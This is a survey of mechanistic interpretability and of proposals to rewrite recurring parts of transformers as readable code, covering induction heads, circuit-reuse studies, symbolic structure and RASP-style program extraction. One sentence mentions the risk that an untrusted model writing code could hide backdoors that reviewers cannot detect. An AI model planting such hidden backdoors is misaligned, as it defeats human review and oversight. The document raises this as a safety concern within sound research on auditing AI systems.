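# Turning recurring parts of neural networks into code: gains for interpretability and reliability, and their limits

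## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough, and nobody writes the steps that the finished network carries out. Large language models, which predict the next piece of a text, are neural networks with billions of weights. Anyone with a copy can run one and measure its outputs, but they would learn almost nothing about how it works by reading the weights the way a programmer reads source code.

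*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes mechanistic interpretability as the bottom-up study of a network's features, neurons, layers and connections, aimed at finding the precise computations that turn inputs into outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code, which programmers call decompilation. Decompiling a network means translating its trained weights into a program that behaves the same way.

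A more ambitious proposal is to replace parts of a trained network with ordinary code, if those parts compute functions simple enough to write down, and to keep only a small learned part that decides which code runs. People could then read, test and audit most of the system. Much of the appeal is that one piece of code might replace many learned parts, because the same function seems to recur in several places in one network, in networks that different people trained separately, and in the repeated tasks of an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools over many steps).

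### Inside a transformer

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has a few hundred entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Each head and MLP block adds its output to the token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

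The residual stream carries information from one component to another in a format that both can use. It does no processing itself. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole space of vectors, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so no single number in the vector has a fixed meaning. Code that exchanges information with the stream has to use whatever undocumented format training happened to produce.

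An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. It computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$. The queries $Q$ and keys $K$ come from multiplying the vectors at all positions by two learned matrices, $d_k$ is the length of one key, and softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one. So $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, while the learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from position $j$. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarizes these two jobs as where the head attends and what it writes. An experimenter can treat them separately, either by recording the attention pattern $A$ and holding it fixed while studying the rest, or by computing the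 pattern with code and leaving the copying to the learned matrices.

An MLP block processes each position separately. It maps the position's vector to a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to the original size. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so replacing every attention head with a perfect program would still leave most of the network unchanged. Elhage and colleagues had much less success understanding MLP blocks than attention heads, and their detailed results came from toy models without MLP blocks.

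A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that causes a particular behaviour. A component can be active whenever some topic comes up and still contribute nothing to the output, so changing it and observing the output gives much better evidence of causation than a correlation does. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for text and images about the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit or an extracted program reproduces what the original computes, under such interventions.

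The commonest intervention is ablation: switch a component off, or fix its output, and see what gets worse. For language models the usual measure of "worse" is perplexity. Over a test text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. If ablating a head raises perplexity from 20 to 20.1, the head contributed little to predicting that text, while a rise to 200 means it contributed a great deal. Because perplexity is an average, it can hide a failure that affects one sentence in ten thousand, which is a real weakness when the claim is about reliability.

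### The induction head

The standard example of a learned function that resembles code is the induction head. If a text contains A followed by B, and later A turns up again, the head raises the probability of B. Something very close to it fits in three lines:

```
for i in reversed(range(len(tokens) - 1)):            # look back through the text
    if tokens[i] == tokens[-1]: return tokens[i + 1]  # same token earlier: predict what followed it
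return None                                           # no earlier copy: do nothing
```

Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a model with only two layers of attention heads. It uses one head from each layer. The first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies its identity forward, so when A is followed by B, the position of B also records that A came just before. When A appears again, the second-layer head compares it with these records, finds the match at B, and copies B into the prediction. If there is no earlier A, the second-layer head attends to the first token of the text and has almost no effect. In the hardest test, a string of random tokens repeated three times, the heads still matched and copied correctly, although ordinary statistics about which word follows which are useless there.

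The three lines of pseudocode above omit several details. A real induction head adds a vector to the stream, which shifts the scores of many tokens at once, rather than returning a token. Where the text has several earlier copies of A, softmax can spread the attention over all of them. The heads also continue sequences that repeat only approximately, and some versions compare more than one preceding token. The function also depends on the first head, so code that replaced only the second would have to work with whatever labels the first leaves in the stream. Anyone who decompiles a component has to decide which of these details belong to the function and which are noise, and the pseudocode omits them without any evidence that they are noise.

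Copying heads are at least recognizable in the weights. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle blocks of three small character-level language models, without the matrices that turn characters into vectors and back. In all 15 runs, Claude's answer included the head that separate measurements had identified as the copying head. When asked what text the models had trained on, Claude answered "English" every time, although one model had trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Roman letters. The test covered only three tiny networks, with Claude as the only reader, but the result fits a common guess in the field that mechanisms are easier to extract from weights than knowledge is.

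### Five premises

The case for rewriting networks as code needs five things to be true.

1. Components recur. The same function appears more than once: in several places in one network, on many inputs, or in separately trained networks.
2. Engineers can extract the components faithfully. A surrogate program, meaning code that computes what a learned component computes and can take its place, has to hold up when it runs inside the model, and on inputs unlike the ones its author looked at.
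3. The learned remainder is small, and the whole system still performs well enough. The learned remainder is everything that stays in weights after extraction. It includes the orchestrating layer, the learned part that chooses which pieces of code run, in what order and on what inputs.
4. The result is easier to understand and audit than the network was.
5. The result is more reliable.

Recurrence mostly affects how much work the translation takes. Engineers could still translate a network whose components all did different things, but they would have to write a program for each one, and auditors would have to read them all. Unfaithful code is a more serious problem than a lack of recurrence, because it is a different system that resembles the original network only on some inputs.

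"Small" is the most ambiguous word in the list. It can refer to the number of parameters, calls to a model, or decisions that the learned part makes. If an orchestrating layer has one percent of the original parameters but still picks every action, most of what an auditor would worry about happens inside it.

Writing a network out in full is also not enough to make it understandable. Elhage and colleagues completely restated a one-layer model as tables that show how much each token raises or lowers the score of every other token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one table has about 2.5 billion entries. They compared their understanding of the result to someone's understanding of a large database, where the algorithm is no longer mysterious but there is too much content to keep in one's head. Code that is short and clear can also still be wrong, so evidence for the fourth premise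 is not evidence for the fifth.

### Where the code sits

The phrase "a neural network combined with code" can describe three quite different designs, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Code can replace a component of a network. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, did this with attention heads. They had a language model write Python functions that take a sentence and return an attention pattern, the matrix $A$ above, and then ran the target model with the function's matrix instead of the head's own. The weights still determined what the head copied along that pattern. The pattern is the more convenient part to replace with code because a grid showing how much each token draws on each other token has a plain meaning, unlike a vector in the residual stream.

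A network can instead stay whole and call outside code by issuing a request in text and receiving a result. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, calls functions that a GPT model writes during play. Segerie and Gédéon, who took Voyager as a precedent for their 2024 proposal, liked that people can read each function and see what the agent can do. The model's weights still determine which function it calls and when.

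Ordinary code can also be in charge and call networks for particular jobs. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Gary Marcus interprets Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code this way, pointing to a 3,167-line file of conventional pattern matching in its leaked source. Marcus is an outside commentator, though, and a language model still writes the code that users ask for. A compiled workflow is a clearer example. It is a program built from records of an agent's past work, and it does that work with few or no model calls. An auditor can follow such a program from start to finish and know in advance where it will call a model whose workings can't be read.

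The full proposal moves between these designs, starting by replacing components with code and ending with a small network that calls code. Success at the first stage is only weak evidence that the last will work. When Hayes and colleagues replace some heads, the rest of the model still does all the orchestrating, so the experiment doesn't test whether a much smaller learned part could do it.

A program can explain a network that stays in use, or it can replace the network. If it explains the network, the network still produces every output. Errors in the program mislead its readers, and the network keeps doing anything the program fails to describe. If the program replaces the network, its errors reach users, but auditors can read the code that runs. One program can serve both purposes. Hayes and colleagues offer their programs as descriptions of heads, then check them by substituting them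 for the heads.

The goals of explaining part of a network and replacing it can conflict, however. Elhage and colleagues noticed that a single attention head, because of the way it stores associations, cannot raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without also raising that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A good explanation has to reproduce this bug, but a good replacement would leave it out and so score lower on match accuracy, the share of inputs on which an extracted program gives the same answers as the original network.

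### How the idea developed

An early version of the scheme circulated on AI-safety forums in the GPT-3 years. It starts from a large network that nobody trusts. Researchers use interpretability tools, automated as far as possible, to describe what each component does. They then build a second model, in which each component is a small network trained to imitate a person following the description. For instance, one component would receive the positions of windows, wheels and bodywork in a picture and report where the car is. The descriptions fit the second model because researchers built it from them, provided that training on human examples yields accurate imitators. The second model would be huge and slow, so researchers would then train one ordinary network to copy it and keep the second model for checking particular cases.

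Builders could compromise by leaving a part as a black box if they could not describe it and thought it harmless, or by adding a small unconstrained network alongside and penalising the system for relying on it. As a refinement, they could use code where an equation captures what a component does, putting the equation in directly instead of training an imitator. The result might look like old-fashioned symbolic AI, but with rules first learned by a network instead of written by hand. The scheme's proponents worried about how large the described parts should be. As a first experiment, they suggested taking the best-understood vision models, replacing as many components as possible with code, people or other models, and measuring how far accuracy fell. The head replacements of Hayes and colleagues are close to that experiment, but on language models.

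Others doubted that the describing step would ever get far enough. In the post *Take 1: We're not going to reverse-engineer the AI*, Steiner (2022) thought that any safety plan that depends on turning networks into fine-grained pseudocode should have very modest goals.

A 2023 forum post, *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, avoids the difficulty by having an untrusted language model write a readable program instead of translating the network into code. After people had checked the program, it would produce the outputs in place of the model. They would not need to trust the model, just as a reader can check a mathematical proof without trusting whoever found it. For medical advice, the model would write an expert system, and reviewers might be able to verify that no input makes it recommend homeopathy. Testing cannot establish this for the language model itself,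 because nobody can try every input. Since the program need not resemble the network inside, it can be judged by how well it does the job rather than by its faithfulness to the network.

The post leaves open whether a readable program exists for every job worth automating, including a chief executive's. It argues that if no such program exists for a job, nobody will fully interpret a network that does the job either, so the worry counts equally against interpretability research. That seems right, but it doesn't address how long the program would be or how anyone would find it. Commenters raised this problem, and one wrote that hard tasks have many edge cases and that a stack of ad hoc rules might well be less robust than a small trained model. The reply was that the main trouble with hand-written systems had always been the labour they took, which a fleet of language models could supply.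 The same exchange raised a condition on the plan, that the model must not hide backdoors in its code that reviewers can't detect.

Segerie and Gédéon, at the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA in France, developed the idea into an engineering routine they called "constructability". Language models propose changes to a plainly coded AI as pull requests, the reviewable edits that software teams use. Automatic tests and reviewers check each edit, and the version history records where it came from and why it was made. The AI may include small neural networks for parts that are too hard to code, and the pair built a modest image recogniser this way. One of their precedents was the chess engine Stockfish, which gained more than 700 rating points while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. The precedent is imperfect because Stockfish adopted deep learning in 2020 and is now a hybrid. Segerie and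 Gédéon acknowledged that the central question was still open: whether plain code, or a modular hybrid, can match systems such as GPT-2 or the game-playing network AlphaZero.

In the most recent version of the proposal, the network does the conversion itself. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built AlexNot, a program with no neural network that solves some of the ARC-AGI puzzles, which are grid problems that each follow their own hidden rule. They do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. For language models, they sketch a coding agent, not yet built, that combines a language model with AlexNot and with DreamCoder, an earlier system that builds a library of reusable functions as it solves problems. The agent would gradually turn itself into a hybrid of network and code. They want this approach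 to suit companies' commercial incentives, so that nobody has to adopt it for safety's sake alone.

By then the old complaint about labour was much weaker. Hayes and colleagues paid about $150 in fees for a language model to write 1,664 programs, one for every attention head in four models.

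## Whether networks contain recurring components

A function can recur in four different ways, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

1. Across places in one network: several attention heads or neurons compute the same thing.
2. Across the inputs of one task: the same components do the work whichever example the network receives.
3. Across tasks: a component that helps with addition also helps with, say, multiple-choice questions.
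4. Across separately trained networks: two groups train two models on different data, and the same function turns up in both.

Extraction works only if components recur across inputs. An engineer studies a component on a limited set of examples, writes code for what it does there, and then relies on the code for new examples. If the network used different components on every new example, the code would cover only the examples the engineer had already seen.

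The other kinds of recurrence mainly save work. Hayes and colleagues, for instance, found that one program often fits many attention heads. Recurrence across networks would let engineers reuse a library of programs across models. Recurrence across tasks also saves work, but a component used in fifty tasks needs a program that is correct on all fifty.

### Inputs and tasks

The most direct measurements come from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which extracted circuits for six tasks from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters (two versions of Gemma 2, two of Llama 3.2, and Qwen3). The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, an easy and a hard set of school science questions, and indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, one of the most studied tasks in interpretability, the model reads a sentence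 such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and should continue with "Mary".

Li and Subramani looked for circuits made of whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks, 234 to 1,188 per model) and circuits made of single MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model). For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every unit by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. They estimated the effects with two attribution methods, which avoid having to switch units off one at a time. Both methods take the difference between a unit's activation on the real input and its activation on an altered input with a different right answer, then multiply it by how sensitive the answer is to that unit. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the sensitivity over several points between the two inputs. Relevance patching (RelP) uses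 modified rules to pass credit for the answer back through the layers.

Call the circuit for example $i$ $C_i$. The task's circuit $S_P$ contains every unit that appears in at least a share $P$ of the examples' circuits, and the main results use $P = 50\%$. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\mathrm{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

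To test whether a circuit belongs to its task in particular, Li and Subramani ablated it by setting its outputs to zero, and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit of task $B$, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tasks, the specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means that ablating a task's own circuit does no more harm to the task than ablating some other task's circuit.

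| Unit | Method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Whole components recur across different tasks, even addition and science questions, almost as much as they recur across inputs to the same task. Individual neurons are specific to their task, but most of the neurons involved differ from one example to the next.

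The high reuse figures for whole components are less impressive than they look, partly because they depend on a lenient threshold. With EAP-IG, mean reuse falls to 60.8% if a component must appear in 85% of the examples and to 38.5% if it must appear in all of them. MLP blocks also dominate the circuits, making up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit with 10% of its 234 components has about 23, so the circuit is close to a list of all the model's MLP blocks and high reuse is almost automatic. Reuse also doesn't guarantee importance. The circuits for true-or-false logic had high reuse, but ablating them did little more damage than ablating random components of the same kinds.

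The neuron figures, however, are stronger evidence of reuse than they seem. If each example's top 10% were a random draw, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 examples, so reuse would be about zero. Reuse of 3.9% implies that the task's circuit holds less than 1% of the model's neurons. Ablating these small sets removed about half of the models' original accuracy, on top of any loss from ablating an equal number of other neurons. Most tasks therefore seem to have a small stable core of neurons (IOI is an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit changed nothing). A program that covered only this core would leave out most of the neurons that each example uses.

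Li and Subramani also looked for components that appear in one task's circuit but not in another's. These mostly failed the specificity test too, except for the components exclusive to addition. Ablating those removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Addition is also the task closest to a textbook algorithm, so it may be an unusually good candidate for extraction, though one task out of six is weak evidence.

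### Choosing the unit to extract

Before translating the circuit for a task, an engineer needs to know which components are in it, and EAP-IG and RelP give different answers. Li and Subramani compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of units that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task score only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks score 0.56. Switching methods therefore changes the list of components more than switching tasks does. If the engineer used only one method, the components selected for translation would depend heavily on that method.

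How much low specificity matters depends on the aim. Hayes and colleagues wrote a program for every head in a model, so they did not need to know which task each head belonged to. When every head is replaced in this way, low specificity mainly means that the engineer must test each program on many kinds of text. It is a much bigger problem for someone who wants to extract a single behaviour, such as the model's addition routine, and leave the rest unchanged. Removing whole components would damage other abilities, and removing just the recurring neurons would leave part of the routine behind.

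Sparse features are directions in a model's activations. Researchers find them by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a few active parts. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that circuits built from these features were only slightly more consistent than circuits built from neurons, and about as specific. They tested features only in that model, and none of their models was larger than 4 billion parameters. A larger model may have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific.

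MLP blocks recur more reliably than any other component in these experiments, but they are probably the hardest to write as short code because each contains thousands of neurons that do different things for different tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads with fairly simple functions. One attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to the words that matter for the given task.

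### Overlap and shared function

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) found that the circuits for ten different tasks all included every MLP block, in models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. A circuit here is the smallest set of connections they could find that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance on a task. Five of the tasks concerned the form of language, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. The other five needed reasoning, recall or keeping track of a situation, such as naming a country's capital.

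The connections overlapped much less. The median overlap between two tasks' circuits was 0.11, and only 0.15 when both tasks were about form. Removing the shared backbone cut the circuits to half their size or less, yet the median overlap only fell to 0.10. When Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole components, overlap was still low for most pairs of tasks, which seems to conflict with the 0.56 that Li and Subramani report. The difference probably comes partly from circuit size. The earlier study's whole-component circuits took up about a quarter of the model, so they had to include many attention heads, whereas MLP blocks can fill most of a 10% circuit.

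Circuits can have different components but the same function, so low overlap between them is not necessarily evidence against recurrence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear case. It uses a copying task of the kind induction heads perform, in which the model should predict D after a sequence like A B C D … A B C. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the models above 70 million parameters, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance.

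Repeated searches on tokens of the same frequency also returned different circuits. A network can have several routes to the same result, and the search keeps whichever it happens not to prune. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on different components. The tests distinguished the two.

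This redundancy supports the idea that functions recur, but it complicates extraction. If a network has three routes to an answer and an engineer replaces one with faulty code, the other two may still produce the right answer, so the faulty code would pass a test it should fail.

A better way to compare two circuits is to run each on the other's inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) did this for variants of single tasks and found cases where neither variant's circuit worked on the other, including on IOI in all three models it tested. Overlap barely separated these failures from the successes, with a median of 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that succeeded in both. So the copying task seems to have one mechanism behind many circuits, while IOI seems to have several.

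Hanna and colleagues ran the same kind of test across tasks. The median circuit for one task about form recovered only 11% of the model's performance on another task about form, and the median was at most 5% when the tasks came from different groups. Related tasks have something in common, but a program that reproduced the circuit for one task would be of almost no use for another.

### One head, several jobs

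*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) shows how IOI can involve several mechanisms even when the same head supplies the answer. Its method, ACC++, traces the model's computation on a single prompt. For each head, it looks for the outputs of earlier components that made the head attend where it did, and for the directions in the residual stream that carried those outputs. Each pair of an earlier component and a direction is a signal.

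In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split into two groups according to the order of the names. In "Mary and John … John gave the bottle to", the answer is the first name in the opening pair, and in "John and Mary … John gave the bottle to" it is the second. The tenth head in the tenth layer moves the answer to the end of the sentence in both cases, but it receives quite different signals. When the answer comes second, four earlier heads all mark it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", so one function recurs in several places in the network. When the answer comes first, this mark would point to the wrong name, and the layer-ten head relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits group by the wording of the prompt more than by the order of the names.

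The multilingual model mGPT reused components across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts for the indirect object identification (IOI) task, but some of the signals between those components were specific to one language.

Changing the question can change what a head does, even when the facts in the prompt stay the same. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) told models whether arrows ran from A to B, from B to C and from A to C, then asked about either the path through B or the direct arrow. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing only the question more than doubled one head's influence on a later head (from 0.0107 to 0.0238 in their units) and flipped the sign of its influence on another.

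They also edited an early activation in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B so that the models read the second fact, although the written instruction still specified the first. The same heads then responded more to the second fact. Knowing the internal context also helped predict how a later head would react to a change in an earlier one. It cut the prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen, compared with a prediction that averaged over the two contexts.

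A head's weights are fixed, so it always computes the same function of its inputs, but one of those inputs is a record of the current task. A surrogate program would need this record as an argument, along with the text. But the record is an undocumented vector, and an engineer who studied the head on only one task might never notice it.

Changes in wording alone can be less disruptive. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), two prompting styles for the same task shared an average of 73% of the attention heads in one task-related class, and those heads produced the same outputs under both styles. A head shared by different tasks often produced different outputs for each.

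Components that look specialised can also be partly general. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examined models' tendency to reuse material from the prompt. Searches on different types of relation between words found different sets of heads, but each set contained a common component whose effect carried over to other types of relation. An engineer would probably do better to write that component once, with adjustments for each relation, than to write a separate program for every set.

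### Separately trained networks

In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Bayat Makou and colleagues list several findings that support it. For example, Pythia models of different sizes have similar circuits for indirect object identification (IOI), and several model families have "successor heads", which continue ordered sequences such as days of the week. However, the Pythia models share a design and training data, so they are hardly independent.

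*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two coding models from different companies, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. For each of 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs, such as a `for` loop, Wilam wrote prompts that had only that construct in common. Wilam defined the construct's circuit as the neurons that fired on every prompt, then removed from the circuit any neurons that also fired when the keyword appeared outside its normal role, such as in a comment, and recorded the fraction that remained.

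Ranking the constructs by this fraction gave fairly similar orders in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust (1 would mean identical rankings). But the fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, and the circuits grew differently from layer to layer. Wilam concludes that the same constructs get their own circuitry in different models, but the location and development of that circuitry differ.

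Even the agreement on "what" is limited evidence for recurring functions, because the measure counts neurons and does not test what they compute. Wilam also finds that the fraction depends heavily on how ambiguous a keyword is, and that ambiguity comes from Python or Rust, not from either model. Two networks could therefore show the same ranking and still handle loops quite differently. If the functions do match, an engineer who moved a program from one model to the other would still have to find the right layer again and rewrite the code that reads and writes its vectors.

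### Modules and message formats

Some AI-safety researchers have argued that networks should contain recurring structure for the same reason that software does. Suppose one part of a network recognises objects and another plans actions. The planning part can use the other's output only if the same message means the same thing each time. When there are too many possible messages to give each its own number, it is efficient to build them from smaller pieces in fixed places, such as the number of people in view followed by what each one is doing. The two parts would then share a data format, and a third part that joined them later could learn this format more easily than it could establish a new one.

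If that is right, the interfaces are the best place to start. Someone who worked out a format could read every message written in it, including messages about things nobody had studied. Editing a message should also have fewer side effects than editing weights, because the channel exists only to pass information between parts. The argument allows for exceptions, since many small specialised routines might each learn their own way of reading the network's knowledge instead of sharing a format.

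A programmer with five years' experience reading the source code of InnoDB, the MySQL database's storage engine, doubted that working software must have clean modules. One InnoDB function runs to more than 1,500 lines, refers to hundreds of variables, and takes part in almost every query that reads data. Developers produced it over two decades of optimisation, largely by reusing whichever variables were at hand. Training a neural network might similarly connect a neuron directly to any other neuron that carries useful information.

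The reply was that 1,500 lines are a small part of a large codebase, that comments divide the function into five phases, and that each condition tests only a few of the hundreds of variables. That seems right about the database, but a transformer is a harder case because every component can read what all the earlier ones wrote to the residual stream, as if every variable in a program were global, and ordinary training does not penalise extra connections.

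Experiments on tiny evolved networks also suggest that modules are not inevitable. Kashtan and Alon reported in 2005 that such networks became modular when their goal kept switching between two combinations of the same subtasks. A later attempt to reproduce this with a somewhat different procedure yielded non-modular networks under every setting tested. Another group got modular networks from a similar task, but by limiting the number of connections.

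The signals that Franco and colleagues traced support a modest version of the interface argument. Most of them used a single direction in the residual stream, so the signals between components seem fairly simple. But they changed with the order of the names and with the language, and they were not always easy to interpret. A short description generated by a language model passed a statistical test for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three models.

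The strongest evidence for a common format comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their method, DISCOVER, tests whether a network's vectors store information as pairs of fillers and roles. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object. Adding up the word vectors alone would give "dogs chase cats" the same total, so the representation has to record which word has which role. DISCOVER approximates the vector for the whole structure as

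$$W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for the filler and $r_i$ is a vector for its role. The operation $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, and $W$ and $b$ convert the sum into the network's coordinates. DISCOVER learns all these values from the network's vectors. The test is to replace the network's vectors with the equation's output and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

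McCoy and colleagues found recurring structure in small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. They tried four architectures on these three tasks, with ten training runs of each combination, and even the worst combination averaged 97.3% correct. They found the same kind of structure in seven large language models, in the vectors at the full stop after a list or sentence.

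They then replaced GPT-OSS-20b's vectors for the varying part of the input, at every layer, in six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting what code returns, and three grammatical transformations. Average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the original on every task. They also tried 31 types of edit to the stored pairs, some of which changed many pairs at once, and the edits worked 90.3% of the time on average. For instance, when they moved "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject, the model answered as if it had read the altered sentence. On every task except arithmetic, the equation also handled combinations of filler and role that they had left out when fitting it, and did so clearly better than it could have if the network stored each pair as a separate item.

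The same format recurs across architectures, training runs and models, as the interface argument predicts, but an engineer could not yet look it up and reuse it. McCoy and colleagues fitted a separate equation for each task and each layer of GPT-OSS, so the general form recurs, but nobody has shown that the particular vectors do. The researchers also chose the roles by hand. For GPT-OSS, the best results came from parsing rules that they wrote for each task, which specified, for example, that an adjective belonged to the object. Their code therefore worked out who did what to whom, which is a large part of understanding a sentence. DISCOVER describes the vectors that a network produces but not how its heads and MLP blocks produce them, so it does not supply programs for those components.

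One result suggests that tidy code could sometimes work better than the part of a network it replaces. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from a language model's vector at the full stop. The decoder got 71% of the sentences exactly right with vectors from GPT-OSS's middle layer, and 96% with the equation's approximations of those vectors, which it had never seen in training. They interpret this as a sign that the network follows the symbolic scheme only roughly and that the equation removes the noise. They also warn that some of the deviations may be useful, for instance in handling the parts of language that don't fit discrete categories. If so, code that leaves them out would lose part of the network's function.

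## Recovering whole programs from small trained networks

For some very small networks, researchers have recovered complete programs that run without the network, as well as the format of its vectors. Each network does a single job, such as sorting a list or checking that brackets match, and anyone can work out the right answer for a given input. These networks are about the easiest test of faithful extraction, so although failure would be a bad sign for language models, success leaves it mostly unclear whether extraction would work on them.

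Researchers have either designed networks so that training is bound to produce something readable, or trained ordinary networks and decompiled them afterwards. Designed networks tend to perform somewhat worse, and the method can't be applied to a network that already exists. Decompiling avoids both problems but fails more often.

### RASP, a language shaped like a transformer

Most of this work uses some version of RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. Its operations mirror the parts of a transformer. `select` compares positions in the text and marks the pairs that satisfy a condition, like an attention pattern. `aggregate` averages values over the marked positions, as an attention head does when it copies information. Element-wise operations transform the value at each position separately, like an MLP block. For instance, a program can find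 the token before each position by using `select` to pair each position with the one before it and `aggregate` to copy the token from there.

A compiler called Tracr translates RASP programs into transformer weights. Recovering a program from trained weights is harder because ordinary training tends to store many features in overlapping directions, while a compiler can give each variable its own place in the residual stream.

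### Networks built to be readable

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) prevented the overlap by design. Each variable has its own block of the residual stream, and each head writes its output to a new block instead of adding it to existing ones. Every head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A learned table pairs each possible query value with a single key value, and the head attends to the nearest position with that key value, or to the start of the text if there is none. In the algorithmic tasks, a variable had at most 16 possible values, so software could print each table as a short series of `if` statements.

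Training is the hard part because gradient descent makes small adjustments, but a head either reads a variable or doesn't. Friedman and colleagues therefore trained a probability for each option and sampled from those probabilities at a "temperature" that they gradually lowered. At a high temperature a head uses a blend of options, and near zero it uses just one. After training, they kept the most likely option for every choice and mechanically converted the result into Python code that behaves identically to the network.

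In a toy task where the model had to recall which number had followed a letter, training rediscovered the two-head induction mechanism, and the model got every test case right. On seven tasks from the RASP paper, five of the programs scored above 99%. The worst, which had to list letters in order of frequency, scored 75.69%. Inputs were at most 8 tokens long, or 16 for the bracket tasks. Ordinary transformers did better on most of the tasks, and their lead grew with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, to more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mostly blame the training method, because it failed to find the perfect programs that a person could write in the same format for many of the tasks.

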